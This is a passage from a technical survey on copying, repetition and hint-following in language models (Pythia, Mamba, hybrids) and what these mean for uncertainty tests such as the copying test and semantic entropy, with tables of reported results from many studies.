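Training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the loss of copying. Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random positions. After 5,000 steps, it continued 93.5 per cent of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7 per cent for the normal model and 13.3 per cent for HAPAX.

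HAPAX did much less harm to abilities that don't depend on copying. Across 34 tasks whose answers are not generally given in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, average accuracy was 19.5 per cent for HAPAX and 20.6 per cent for the normal model. When no example contained the correct answer, HAPAX scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1 per cent. Some of the normal model's success had come from copying an answer out of the examples.

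The main exception was a group of three tasks that involve whole sentences, including judging whether a text is positive or negative. Under the standard procedure, the normal model scored 39.2 per cent on these tasks and HAPAX scored 9.4. But when the correct answer was excluded from the examples, HAPAX scored 18.1 per cent and the normal model 4.7.

The ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model still averaged 40 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the top ten in the normal model. But when Şahin and colleagues ablated the HAPAX heads one at a time, they found that six had been lowering the probability of the repeated token.

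HAPAX may also teach a model to avoid repetition. Among the tokens that still count towards the loss, "Vänern" never follows a second "Lake", so the model can lower its loss by ruling it out. The model's accuracy at repeating natural text fell during training, which fits this explanation.

### Repetitive training text and repetitive output

Several other studies measured how often models fall into loops when they write freely. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, used a score called rep-2, the share of adjacent word pairs in a text that are repeats:

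rep-2 = 1 − (number of different pairs / total number of pairs)

"The cat saw the cat" contains four pairs, three of them different, so its rep-2 is 25 per cent.

Li and colleagues took five datasets, four of them from the Pile, and sorted the texts in each by rep-2, a measure of repetition. They then divided each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold. This is only a correlation, because highly repetitive texts may also differ in subject and style.

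To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained GPT-2 on the full datasets with "repetition dropout", which randomly blocks attention to word sequences that recur in the training text, so the model can't always rely on an earlier occurrence. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives rep-2, in per cent, for text the models generated by greedy decoding.

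| Dataset | Normal training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.05 | 38.33 | 9.78 | 3.56 |
| FreeLaw | 51.74 | 38.82 | 10.15 | 2.77 |
| OpenWebText2 | 73.96 | 63.43 | 25.24 | 4.53 |

Blocking repeated sequences reduced repetition far more than blocking random tokens did. It also made the models worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity on Wikitext-103, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.98 to 28.26, so some of what a model learns from repetition is evidently useful.

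Li and colleagues also found signs of selective copying in an ordinary GPT-2 model. They sorted 300 repeated word pairs into grammatical phrases, fixed expressions and words tied to the subject of the text. Hiding a pair's earlier occurrence clearly lowered the probability of the subject-related words but hardly affected the other two groups. GPT-2 therefore relied on copying mainly for words that could not be predicted from grammar and common usage. These include names, but Li and colleagues did not compare cases where the model lacks a fact with cases where several continuations are acceptable.

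Fine-tuning can change how much a model repeats itself. Llama 2 7B wrote text with a rep-2 of 47.79 per cent. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 15.08 per cent. Fine-tuning it instead on more repetitive instruction data, built from Wikipedia text, raised it to 54.10 per cent.

*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) reports that the arrangement of sentences in the training data greatly affected how often GPT-2 got stuck repeating itself. A model trained on ordinary Wikipedia text fell into loops in 60.42 per cent of the texts it wrote. With sentences in random order, the rate rose to 96.04 per cent. When neighbouring sentences were random but shared almost no words, the rate was only 1.67 per cent.

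Guan and Huang also found that GPT-2 learns to repeat first. Early in training, it predicted a token already in the context at about 90 per cent of positions, and it only gradually learned to predict new ones. So too little training could make a model copy too much, but this explanation fits Pythia poorly. Pythia 1.4B was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, and the smaller Pythia models on more, compared with about 140 for LLaMA 7B, assuming a trillion training tokens.

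Repetitive data can't be the only source of models' habit of repeating. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small transformers on a mathematical task whose sequences contain almost no repetition. Even so, early in training, the models' outputs consisted of only a few distinct tokens.

These loops are also an imperfect guide to how a model responds to a hint, because *Repetitions are not all alike* found that partly different attention heads are involved when the prompt supplies the repeated text. Repetition dropout might therefore stop loops without making a model more selective about hints.

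### Adding copying exercises to pretraining

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *What Matters More for In-Context Learning Under Matched Compute Budgets*, added exercises to the deduplicated Pile solely to train models to copy. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each version of a given size.

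In the two smaller models, the exercises made strong induction heads appear two to three layers earlier. In the largest model, natural text alone produced more of these heads, and in earlier layers, than training with the exercises did.

The copying exercises did not consistently improve learning from examples, and they made every model worse at predicting natural text. Perplexity rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Models trained on natural text alone relied more on their induction heads. At the smallest size, ablating the top heads cut their score on a set of simple in-context tasks by 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for models trained with the exercises.

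*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found a more consistent effect with a different method. It inserted synthetic text with repetitive structure into the training of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, at the stage when induction heads normally form. The heads developed faster at every size. Together, the two studies suggest that adding repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads in small models but may be unnecessary in larger ones, for which ordinary text contains enough repetition.

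### Predictions for the copying test

None of these studies ran a copying test, so we can only infer what their results imply for one. Those inferences depend on how each kind of training would change a model's response to hints about missing facts and about open choices.

| Training condition | Likely response to a hint | Likely result of the copying test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents duplicated at the most damaging rate | Weak for both | About the same as plain entropy |
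| Phrases recur reliably, whether factual or not | Strong for both | Poor |
| Facts recur more reliably than open choices | Strong for facts, weaker for open choices | Good |
| HAPAX or repetition dropout | Weak for both, or avoidance of the hint | About the same as plain entropy |
| Added copying exercises | Stronger for both in small models, little change in larger ones | Worse in small models |

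If hints have little effect, the entropy after a hint stays close to the original entropy, so the test adds nothing to the original measurement. The test would also fail if the model avoided repeating the hint. For example, if a model gives three continuations probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and rules out one of the likelier two because it appears in the prompt, the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy falls from 1.52 to 0.92 bits. The entropy would fall this way whether the model was missing a fact or making an open choice.

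Pythia's verbatim repetition seems best explained by training data in which phrases of all kinds recur reliably. The Pile contains computer code and legal documents, where long passages often recur word for word, including both names and freely chosen words. But LLaMA's corpus also contains code, and nobody seems to have compared how reliably phrases recur in the two corpora. Researchers could measure this separately for names and freely chosen words, both within documents and across separators, by counting word pairs, without any new training.

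The HAPAX models, whose weights Şahin and colleagues have released, would allow a more direct test. The normal model and the HAPAX model have the same corpus, architecture and training settings, and differ only in whether training rewarded copying. Running the copying test on both, with labels from a stronger model, would show whether the normal model over-copies as Pythia does and whether removing the reward for copying changes the AUROC.

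## What differs between families when the training corpus is the same

EleutherAI trained both Pythia and GPT-Neo, an older transformer family, on the Pile, and other groups used the same corpus for RWKV and Mamba. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of attending to each token separately. The corpus alone can't explain differences in behaviour between these families.

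Mamba and Pythia are especially closely matched. Gu and Dao (2023) report in *Mamba* that the two share a tokenizer, a training length of 300 billion tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens. The two models differ mainly in architecture and training recipe. RWKV has the same tokenizer and training length, but its context was 1,024 tokens.

### A census of self-repetition

Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* covers 17 pretrained models, seven of them in a size-matched comparison on the Pile. It starts each model from two random tokens and always takes the most probable next token, given only the latest two:

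xₜ₊₁ = argmaxₓ p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Nothing is random after the start, so the sequence must eventually cycle. In the simplest cycle, one token follows itself forever. For example, after two newlines the model may always predict another newline. The census runs each model from 96 starts and reports φ, the share of starts that end in a single repeating token. A model counts as a funnel if φ is at least 0.30 and at least 30 per cent of the starts end at the same token.

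| Model | φ | Share ending at the most common token | Most common token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| RWKV 430M | 0.010 | 0.521 | "time" |
| Mamba 370M | 0.010 | 0.823 | "first" |
| Pythia 160M | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| RWKV 169M | 0.000 | 0.474 | newline |
| Mamba 130M | 0.000 | 0.573 | "The" |

Among these models, only Pythia is a funnel. Every model stayed in the same class with a second set of random starts. Funnels are common elsewhere. Eight of the 17 models in the census are funnels, and they span seven families and five corpora.

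Attention alone doesn't explain self-repetition. RWKV and Mamba, which don't use attention, don't repeat themselves, but neither does GPT-Neo, which is a transformer. Model size doesn't explain the difference either. Pythia's φ ranged from 0.365 to 0.802 in models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo's never exceeded 0.052 in models with 125 million to 2.7 billion.

The families differ more in whether their sequences stay at a destination than in which destination they reach. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, 59 per cent of the starts lead to the newline, a higher share than in Pythia 410M, but almost none stay there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines the destination and that something about the trained network determines whether it repeats. The census doesn't identify what that is, but candidates include the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data.

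One corpus-based theory predicts that loops gather on "high-inflow" tokens, which are likely to follow many different tokens. The census compared each model's most common endpoint with 50 tokens of similar frequency, and the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model. Without that comparison, the most common endpoint had high inflow in 12 of the 13 models the census could check, but common tokens generally do.

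### Pythia with and without duplicates

The census also compares Pythia 410M with the version that EleutherAI trained on deduplicated data. φ was 0.458 for the standard model and 0.427 for the deduplicated one, a difference of three starts out of 96. Both models settled on the newline. At face value, these results suggest that removing duplicated documents made almost no difference.

This is weak evidence that duplication doesn't matter, because the deduplicated model trained on its smaller corpus for about one and a half passes, which repeated many of the remaining documents.

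EleutherAI's intermediate checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison. The deduplicated model finishes its first pass through its data at about 207 billion tokens, and a standard checkpoint exists for the same amount of training. Running the census on both checkpoints would exclude the effect of the second pass without training a new model.

Even a clean null result would support only a narrow conclusion, because the Pile's duplicates may fall outside the most damaging range and deduplication leaves most repetition within documents intact.

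### A measure that a short prompt can overturn

The census shows each model two tokens at a time, far fewer than any uncertainty test would. A companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), widened the window to 16 tokens. φ fell to zero in four of six models and to 0.10 or less in a fifth model.

Putting nine tokens from a table of contents in front of the window also changed φ, which fell from 0.427 to 0.016 in deduplicated Pythia 410M but rose from 0.214 to 0.979 in Falcon3-1B. A few words of context can therefore remove the tendency that distinguishes Pythia in the census. In the in-context copying test, Pythia copies verbatim after whole sentences, so this copying may well have a different cause.

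The effect of a single boundary token is more relevant to that test, which stopped working on LLaMA without its separators. Adding one beginning-of-sequence token raised φ from 0.214 to 0.906 in Falcon3-1B and lowered it by 0.42 in deduplicated Pythia 410M. The same kind of token can evidently encourage repetition in one model and suppress it in another. Vera Zúñiga checked whether the change in attention to the first token predicted the direction of the effect, and it did in two of five models, no better than chance. However, these runs started from random tokens, where attention to the first token is less regular than on real text.

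The census compares finished models, so it can't establish what causes their differences. It also contains no questions or facts. Nobody seems to have compared its classes with uncertainty test results, so a funnel could be a good or a bad candidate for the copying test.

### Weak models repeat and stronger ones invent

Size and training length affect what models do when they lack knowledge. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi and colleagues studied this within families, where the corpus and architecture stay largely the same. They wrote 95 questions that each ask for 25 answers but have no more than 15 correct ones. One asks for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. A model that runs out of answers must repeat itself, invent something or stop.

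Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier items. Larger ones gave more right answers but also invented more answers. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend with size. Asking for 25 answers did not create the pattern. When the prompt gave no number, the average number of repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as Pythia models grew, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself. With further training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones, and repeated itself less. Pythia 12B and OLMo changed in the same way.

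Ivgi and colleagues replaced the subjects of list questions with made-up names, such as a manga artist who doesn't exist, so that no answer could be right. None of the models declined to answer. Invented answers rose from about 15 per cent in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones, while repetition became less common.

This is a problem for any test that treats repetition as a sign of missing knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model repeats itself in 80 of 100 cases where it lacks the answer, that a larger model does so in 40, and that neither repeats itself when it has the answer. A detector that flags repetition would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the small model and 0.70 on the large one. It would miss 60 cases on the large model and 20 on the small one, although both models lack the answer in all 100.

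Within a single list, models usually gave right answers first, then invented ones, and repeated themselves only at the end. A detector that relies on repetition would therefore react only after the false answers had appeared, and a one-word answer may end before any repetition begins. Raising the sampling temperature on Pythia 12B made it repeat itself less and invent more, so a user could weaken the detector without changing the model.

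These results are about loops rather than hints, so they don't apply directly to the copying test. They do show that the Pythia models on which the test failed, all with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, were in the size range most prone to repetition. But repetition would help the test if models repeated themselves only when they lacked knowledge. The test fails when a model also repeats hints about open choices. The list questions all ask for facts, so they can't show whether small models do that.

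### Copying with a fixed memory

An attention layer stores a separate record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent model's memory does not. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that this limits exact copying. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, and once the model has read a string, its copy depends only on that state. It can therefore copy at most 2ᵇ different strings correctly. Since an alphabet of D symbols gives Dᴸ strings of length L, the error rate on random strings is at least

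1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A string of 300 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet contains about 1,410 bits of information. A model whose state holds fewer than 1,409 bits must fail on more than half of such strings.

Real models have much larger states. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a thousand 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The proof therefore doesn't explain failures on short prompts. However, a model with enough memory may still not learn to use it for copying.

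In one set of experiments, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 tokens from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model needed. When the models were trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer than that, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually as length increased.

The gap also appeared between pretrained models that shared a corpus and tokenizer. Given two copies of a passage and the first word of a third, Pythia 410M continued the third copy far more accurately than Mamba 2.8B. It was also better at finding a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries. However, Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B did about equally well on questions about short paragraphs.

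Ordinary measures of quality would not reveal this weakness. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) found that Mamba predicted Wikipedia text better than Pythia at every size compared. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) found that Mamba 2.8B was about as accurate as Pythia on tasks with worked examples in the prompt.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, separated the effects of memory from those of training more directly. They trained models of about 340 million parameters on the same 15 billion tokens, changing only the component that carries information between tokens. One model used standard attention, and the others used linear attention, a recurrent substitute with a fixed-size state. They then measured how well the models predicted each token in the second copy of a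 passage when always given the correct preceding tokens.

When a 2,048-token passage was repeated, standard attention predicted 95.4 per cent of the tokens in the second copy correctly, and DeltaNet, a recurrent design, predicted 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did little better than it did without the first copy, when it could still guess about half the tokens from the wording. After training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens. Its memory had therefore been large enough, but training on ordinary text had not taught it to copy. The copying training also reduced its accuracy without a first copy from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

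The gap between the recurrent models and standard attention is smaller at the distances typical of the copying test. When a rare token reappeared within 511 tokens, following the same token as before, the recurrent models gave it a geometric mean probability 12 to 21 per cent lower than standard attention did. At 512 tokens or more, it was 41 to 57 per cent lower.

In another experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and counted how often each model gave the replacement. This resembles a copying test with a false hint.

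| Prompt | Standard attention | Best recurrent design |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| The four words before the answer | 73.8% | 60.3% |

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the architecture. The copying test repeats the exact words before the hint, the condition that most encourages copying in both designs.

Running the test on Mamba could help explain why it fails on Pythia. Both families use the same tokenizer, and so the same boundary tokens, and short prompts should fit in Mamba's memory. If Mamba also copied hints regardless of the question, the shared corpus or tokenizer would be a likely cause. If only Pythia did, its architecture or training recipe would be more likely.

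### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine the two designs. Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Granite 4.0 and Nemotron-H mix a few attention layers with more recurrent ones. The closest large-scale comparison is in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), where Merrill, Li and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter model much like Olmo 3 7B but replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The replaced layers could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens.

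In a smaller experiment, a hybrid trained to retrieve one bit from a long list was perfect at every length tested, while a purely recurrent model's accuracy fell to 68 per cent with 128 bits. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and other long-context tasks, the large hybrid scored 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, against 95.8 for Olmo 3. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context. A few attention layers evidently restore most of the ability to retrieve exact text.

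The hybrid models Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B use attention to retrieve items from their context. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let both models read a context, then erased either the attention layers' records or the recurrent state. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up items when they had only the attention records, but scored zero when they had only the recurrent state. The recurrent state mattered for other tasks, such as following an instruction to answer in French.

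Recurrent layers still help determine what the model retrieves. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models on prompts that gave a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key, which the models answered correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran Qwen3.5-9B on one prompt but inserted the output of one block of recurrent layers from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model answered the other question in 97 to 99 per cent of cases.

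A hybrid model should therefore be able to copy a short hint easily. Both its recurrent layers and its attention heads may affect whether it copies selectively, so measuring only its induction heads could miss part of the mechanism.

### Uncertainty tests on recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers have rarely run uncertainty tests on recurrent or hybrid models. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) noted that work on detecting hallucinations dealt almost exclusively with transformers. No study since then seems to have set out to check whether the copying test or semantic entropy works on recurrent or hybrid models.

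Huang and colleagues measured how often the models gave false or unfaithful answers, not whether a detector could identify them. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a test will transfer between families. On questions about obscure facts, the recurrent model FalconMamba was right 0.7 per cent of the time and Falcon, a similar transformer, 17.5 per cent. When a prompt called for an unusual ending to a familiar proverb, FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. FalconMamba thus recalled fewer facts but was better at following the prompt when it conflicted with a memorised phrase. A copying test might wrongly count this tendency to follow the prompt as ignorance. However, Mamba and Pythia, which had much less training, did not show the same contrast.

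*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) tested a hybrid model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two Qwen3 transformers on multiple-choice questions, measuring the AUROC and calibration of their confidence. The hybrid did best on the reported confidence measures, but it also belongs to a newer generation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its architecture.

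## Consistency sampling and the loss of variation after post-training

Consistency sampling puts no hint in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on how a model responds to one. Disagreement among repeated answers is a good sign of missing knowledge only if a model varies its answers when it doesn't know and repeats the same answer when it does. Base models often come close to this because of how they are pretrained. Post-training can reduce the variation, by an amount that seems to differ between models.

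### Semantic entropy in three steps

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, token probabilities mix uncertainty about what an answer means with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Semantic entropy tries to measure only the first:

1. Sample N answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

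The second step usually uses two-way entailment, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Vänern is in southern Sweden" implies "Vänern is in Sweden", but the second doesn't imply the first, so a strict classifier would put them in separate groups.

For the third step, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the version that uses each group's share of the N answers as its probability.

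Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked which country Vänern is in.

| Answer | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Sweden" | 3 | Sweden |
| "In Sweden" | 2 | Sweden |
| "It's in Sweden" | 1 | Sweden |
| "Norway" | 2 | Norway |
| "In Norway" | 1 | Norway |
| "Finland" | 1 | Finland |

The ten answers have an entropy of 2.45 bits when counted as six different strings. Grouping them by meaning gives three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.30 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if each had a different meaning.

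The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, so it needs access to those probabilities, while the counting version needs only the text. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang and colleagues cite 2026 work by other researchers showing that both versions underestimate the true semantic entropy. Small samples miss rare answers. For example, an answer that the model gives 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing among ten samples. The researchers propose correcting for this by estimating how many meanings are possible.

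Answers can also be grouped by their embeddings, which are vectors computed from each answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) finds that grouping by embeddings can replace the entailment classifier without a substantial loss in performance.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies the same idea to longer texts. It samples more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support the statements in the original response. If a biography gives a birth year that no other sample repeats, the year is suspect. The paper compares five ways of measuring support, including entailment, the frequency of word sequences, and prompting a language model to judge it directly. On articles written by GPT-3 and annotated for accuracy, the method could outperform scores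 based on the model's token probabilities.

These early results were encouraging. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) gives a range of 0.72 to 0.89 for the published AUROCs of sampling-based and token-based methods, including these two, on individual benchmarks.

### Why pretraining can produce calibrated meanings

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why the spread of its sampled answers should match its chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They define semantic confidence as the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest meaning group, which is 0.6 in the Vänern example. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that the largest group is right for 60 per cent of the questions with a confidence of 0.6.

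Their argument starts with a model that is not calibrated. Suppose that on a set of questions the largest group has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60 per cent of the time. We could then adjust the probability p(z) of each possible answer z:

p′(z) ∝ p(z) × e^τ if z is in the largest group, and p(z) otherwise

With τ = −0.44, the group's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the relative probabilities of the answers within it stay the same. The only part of the loss that changes is the part that depends on whether the right answer is in the group. Before the adjustment, it averages

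−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.004 bits

Afterwards, it averages

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Training minimises this loss, so it should already have made any improvement this simple.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly. To make every answer that means "Sweden" less likely, it must change the probability of first tokens such as "In", which could also begin "In Norway". It therefore needs to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with each meaning, which it can do without identifying the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such predictions at every point in the answer, a small extra circuit can make the adjustment.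 They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds all the improvements that are easy for the model to learn.

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. Training on preferences or rewards can break this calibration because it optimises something other than the pretraining loss. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

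### Calibration of base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (Gemma appears as "Gemini" in the paper's text). They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations.

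| Model | Answer style | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | One word or one sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought, mathematics | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | One word or one sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought, mathematics | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Size made little difference to calibration. Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

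Base models are underconfident with chain of thought because their chains of reasoning often go wrong in different ways. The most common answer might make up only 60 per cent of the sampled answers and still be right almost every time.

Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate the effects of the stages of post-training. The first was the base model, and the second had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example responses with the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. As the theory predicts, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated.

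Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models were better calibrated when the add-on predicted this distribution more accurately. This evidence is limited because most of the poorly predicted cases were chain-of-thought answers, which differ from short answers in other ways too. The exception was the smallest model answering in sentences, which was also hard to predict and poorly calibrated.

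These experiments measured calibration, not ranking. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on half its questions and 0.5 on the rest, the AUROC of its confidence is 0.74. Post-training might raise these values to 0.999 and 0.97 without changing which answers are right. The model would then be grossly overconfident, but with unlimited samples its AUROC would still be 0.74, because the order of the confidence values is the same.

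With only ten samples, however, all ten would agree on 99 per cent of the questions in the first half and 74 per cent of those in the second. Most questions would tie, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.56. Overconfidence therefore makes the ranking worse when disagreement is too rare to show up in a small sample.

### Single-cluster rates before and after post-training

Liu used the single-cluster rate, the share of questions for which all sampled answers fall into one group, to measure how often disagreement disappears completely. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For most comparisons between models, Liu sampled ten answers to each of the first 200 questions at temperature 1.

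| Model | Post-training | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Complete | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Complete | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Complete | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral-7B) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.0% | 9.46 |
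| Tulu-3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | SFT, DPO and rewards for checkable answers | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Qwen comparison is the most convincing because the two versions have the same architecture and size, and Liu compressed both to 4 bits per parameter. The post-trained version's answers all fell into one group for 57 of the 200 questions, compared with 2 for the base model. Qwen has not released the intermediate versions, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

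Liu attributes the loss mainly to DPO, based on Zephyr. But the rates for the three Mistral versions correspond to 0, 3 and 8 questions, so the SFT and DPO versions differ by five questions. The mean number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, which suggests that SFT reduced variety about as much as DPO did. In Tulu-3, the stages after SFT increased the mean number of groups, and only one question had a single group at the end.

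Zephyr and Tulu-3 show that preference training need not remove much variety. Comparing them can't establish which feature of the training matters, because they have different base models and preference data, and Tulu-3 had an additional stage of reinforcement learning.

The comparison between families is no better controlled. The Qwen model has 14 billion parameters, the Mistral model 7 billion and the LLaMA model 3 billion, and each developer used its own post-training recipe. With one size per family, the comparison can't separate the effects of size, pretraining and post-training.

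More variety also does not always improve an uncertainty test. The base models averaged more than nine groups out of a possible ten, so their semantic entropy must have been close to the maximum on most questions, leaving little difference by which to rank them.

### How the grouping method changes the rate

The way Liu grouped the answers may partly explain those near-maximal counts. The main method compares the sets of adjacent character pairs in two answers and groups the answers together if the sets share at least 40 per cent of their combined pairs. This measures wording more than meaning. It would group "Vänern is in Sweden" with "Vänern is not in Sweden" but could separate two answers that agree in different words. If base models vary their wording more than post-trained ones do, the method would exaggerate the difference between them.

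Other methods give very different rates for the post-trained Qwen3-14B. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the rate was 40 per cent with character overlap and 79 per cent with embeddings. Both methods can also be compared with entailment on the first 200 questions.

| Grouping method | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, three classifiers | 6.0–9.0% |
| Character overlap | 28.5% |
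| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |

Changing the grouping method could remove the difference between families. Mistral-7B had a rate of 1.0 per cent with character overlap, but 78 and 92 per cent with two embedding models on a smaller set of 50 questions. With embeddings, Mistral seems to lose about as much variety as Qwen.

Some of the reported figures also contradict each other. A stricter threshold requires more overlap before two answers are merged, so it can only create more groups and should lower the single-cluster rate. The rate does fall in Liu's appendix, from 59 to 28.7 per cent, but in the main text it rises from 28 to 55 per cent as the threshold becomes stricter. In another check, on 30 questions, a Mistral model compressed to 4 bits had a rate of 63.3 per cent at one threshold, compared with 26.7 per cent for an 8-bit version, although the two matched at a stricter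 threshold. Compression may therefore affect the results more than Liu's conclusion suggests.

The length limit also matters. When Liu raised it from 40 to 200 tokens on 50 questions, Qwen's rate fell from 32 to 8 per cent. Longer answers leave more room for real disagreement, but they also overlap less in wording, and the method can't separate these two effects.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, had less effect. With five samples per question, going from 0.3 to 1.5 only reduced Qwen's rate from 62 to 38 per cent.

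The evidence supports the claim that post-training made Qwen3-14B's answers much more alike, but it isn't enough to give precise rates for different families or rank them reliably.

### What tied scores do to the AUROC

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.500 on questions whose answers all fall into one group. The score must be 0.500 because every such question has an entropy of zero, so all the comparisons are ties. It is more useful to measure how much these ties hurt the test overall.

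On TruthfulQA, they can't be the main problem. The table gives Liu's AUROCs for the post-trained Qwen3-14B, with answers grouped by character overlap. Token entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions as it writes a single answer.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One group (40%) | 0.500 | 0.603 |
| Several groups (60%) | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| All | 0.548 | 0.599 |

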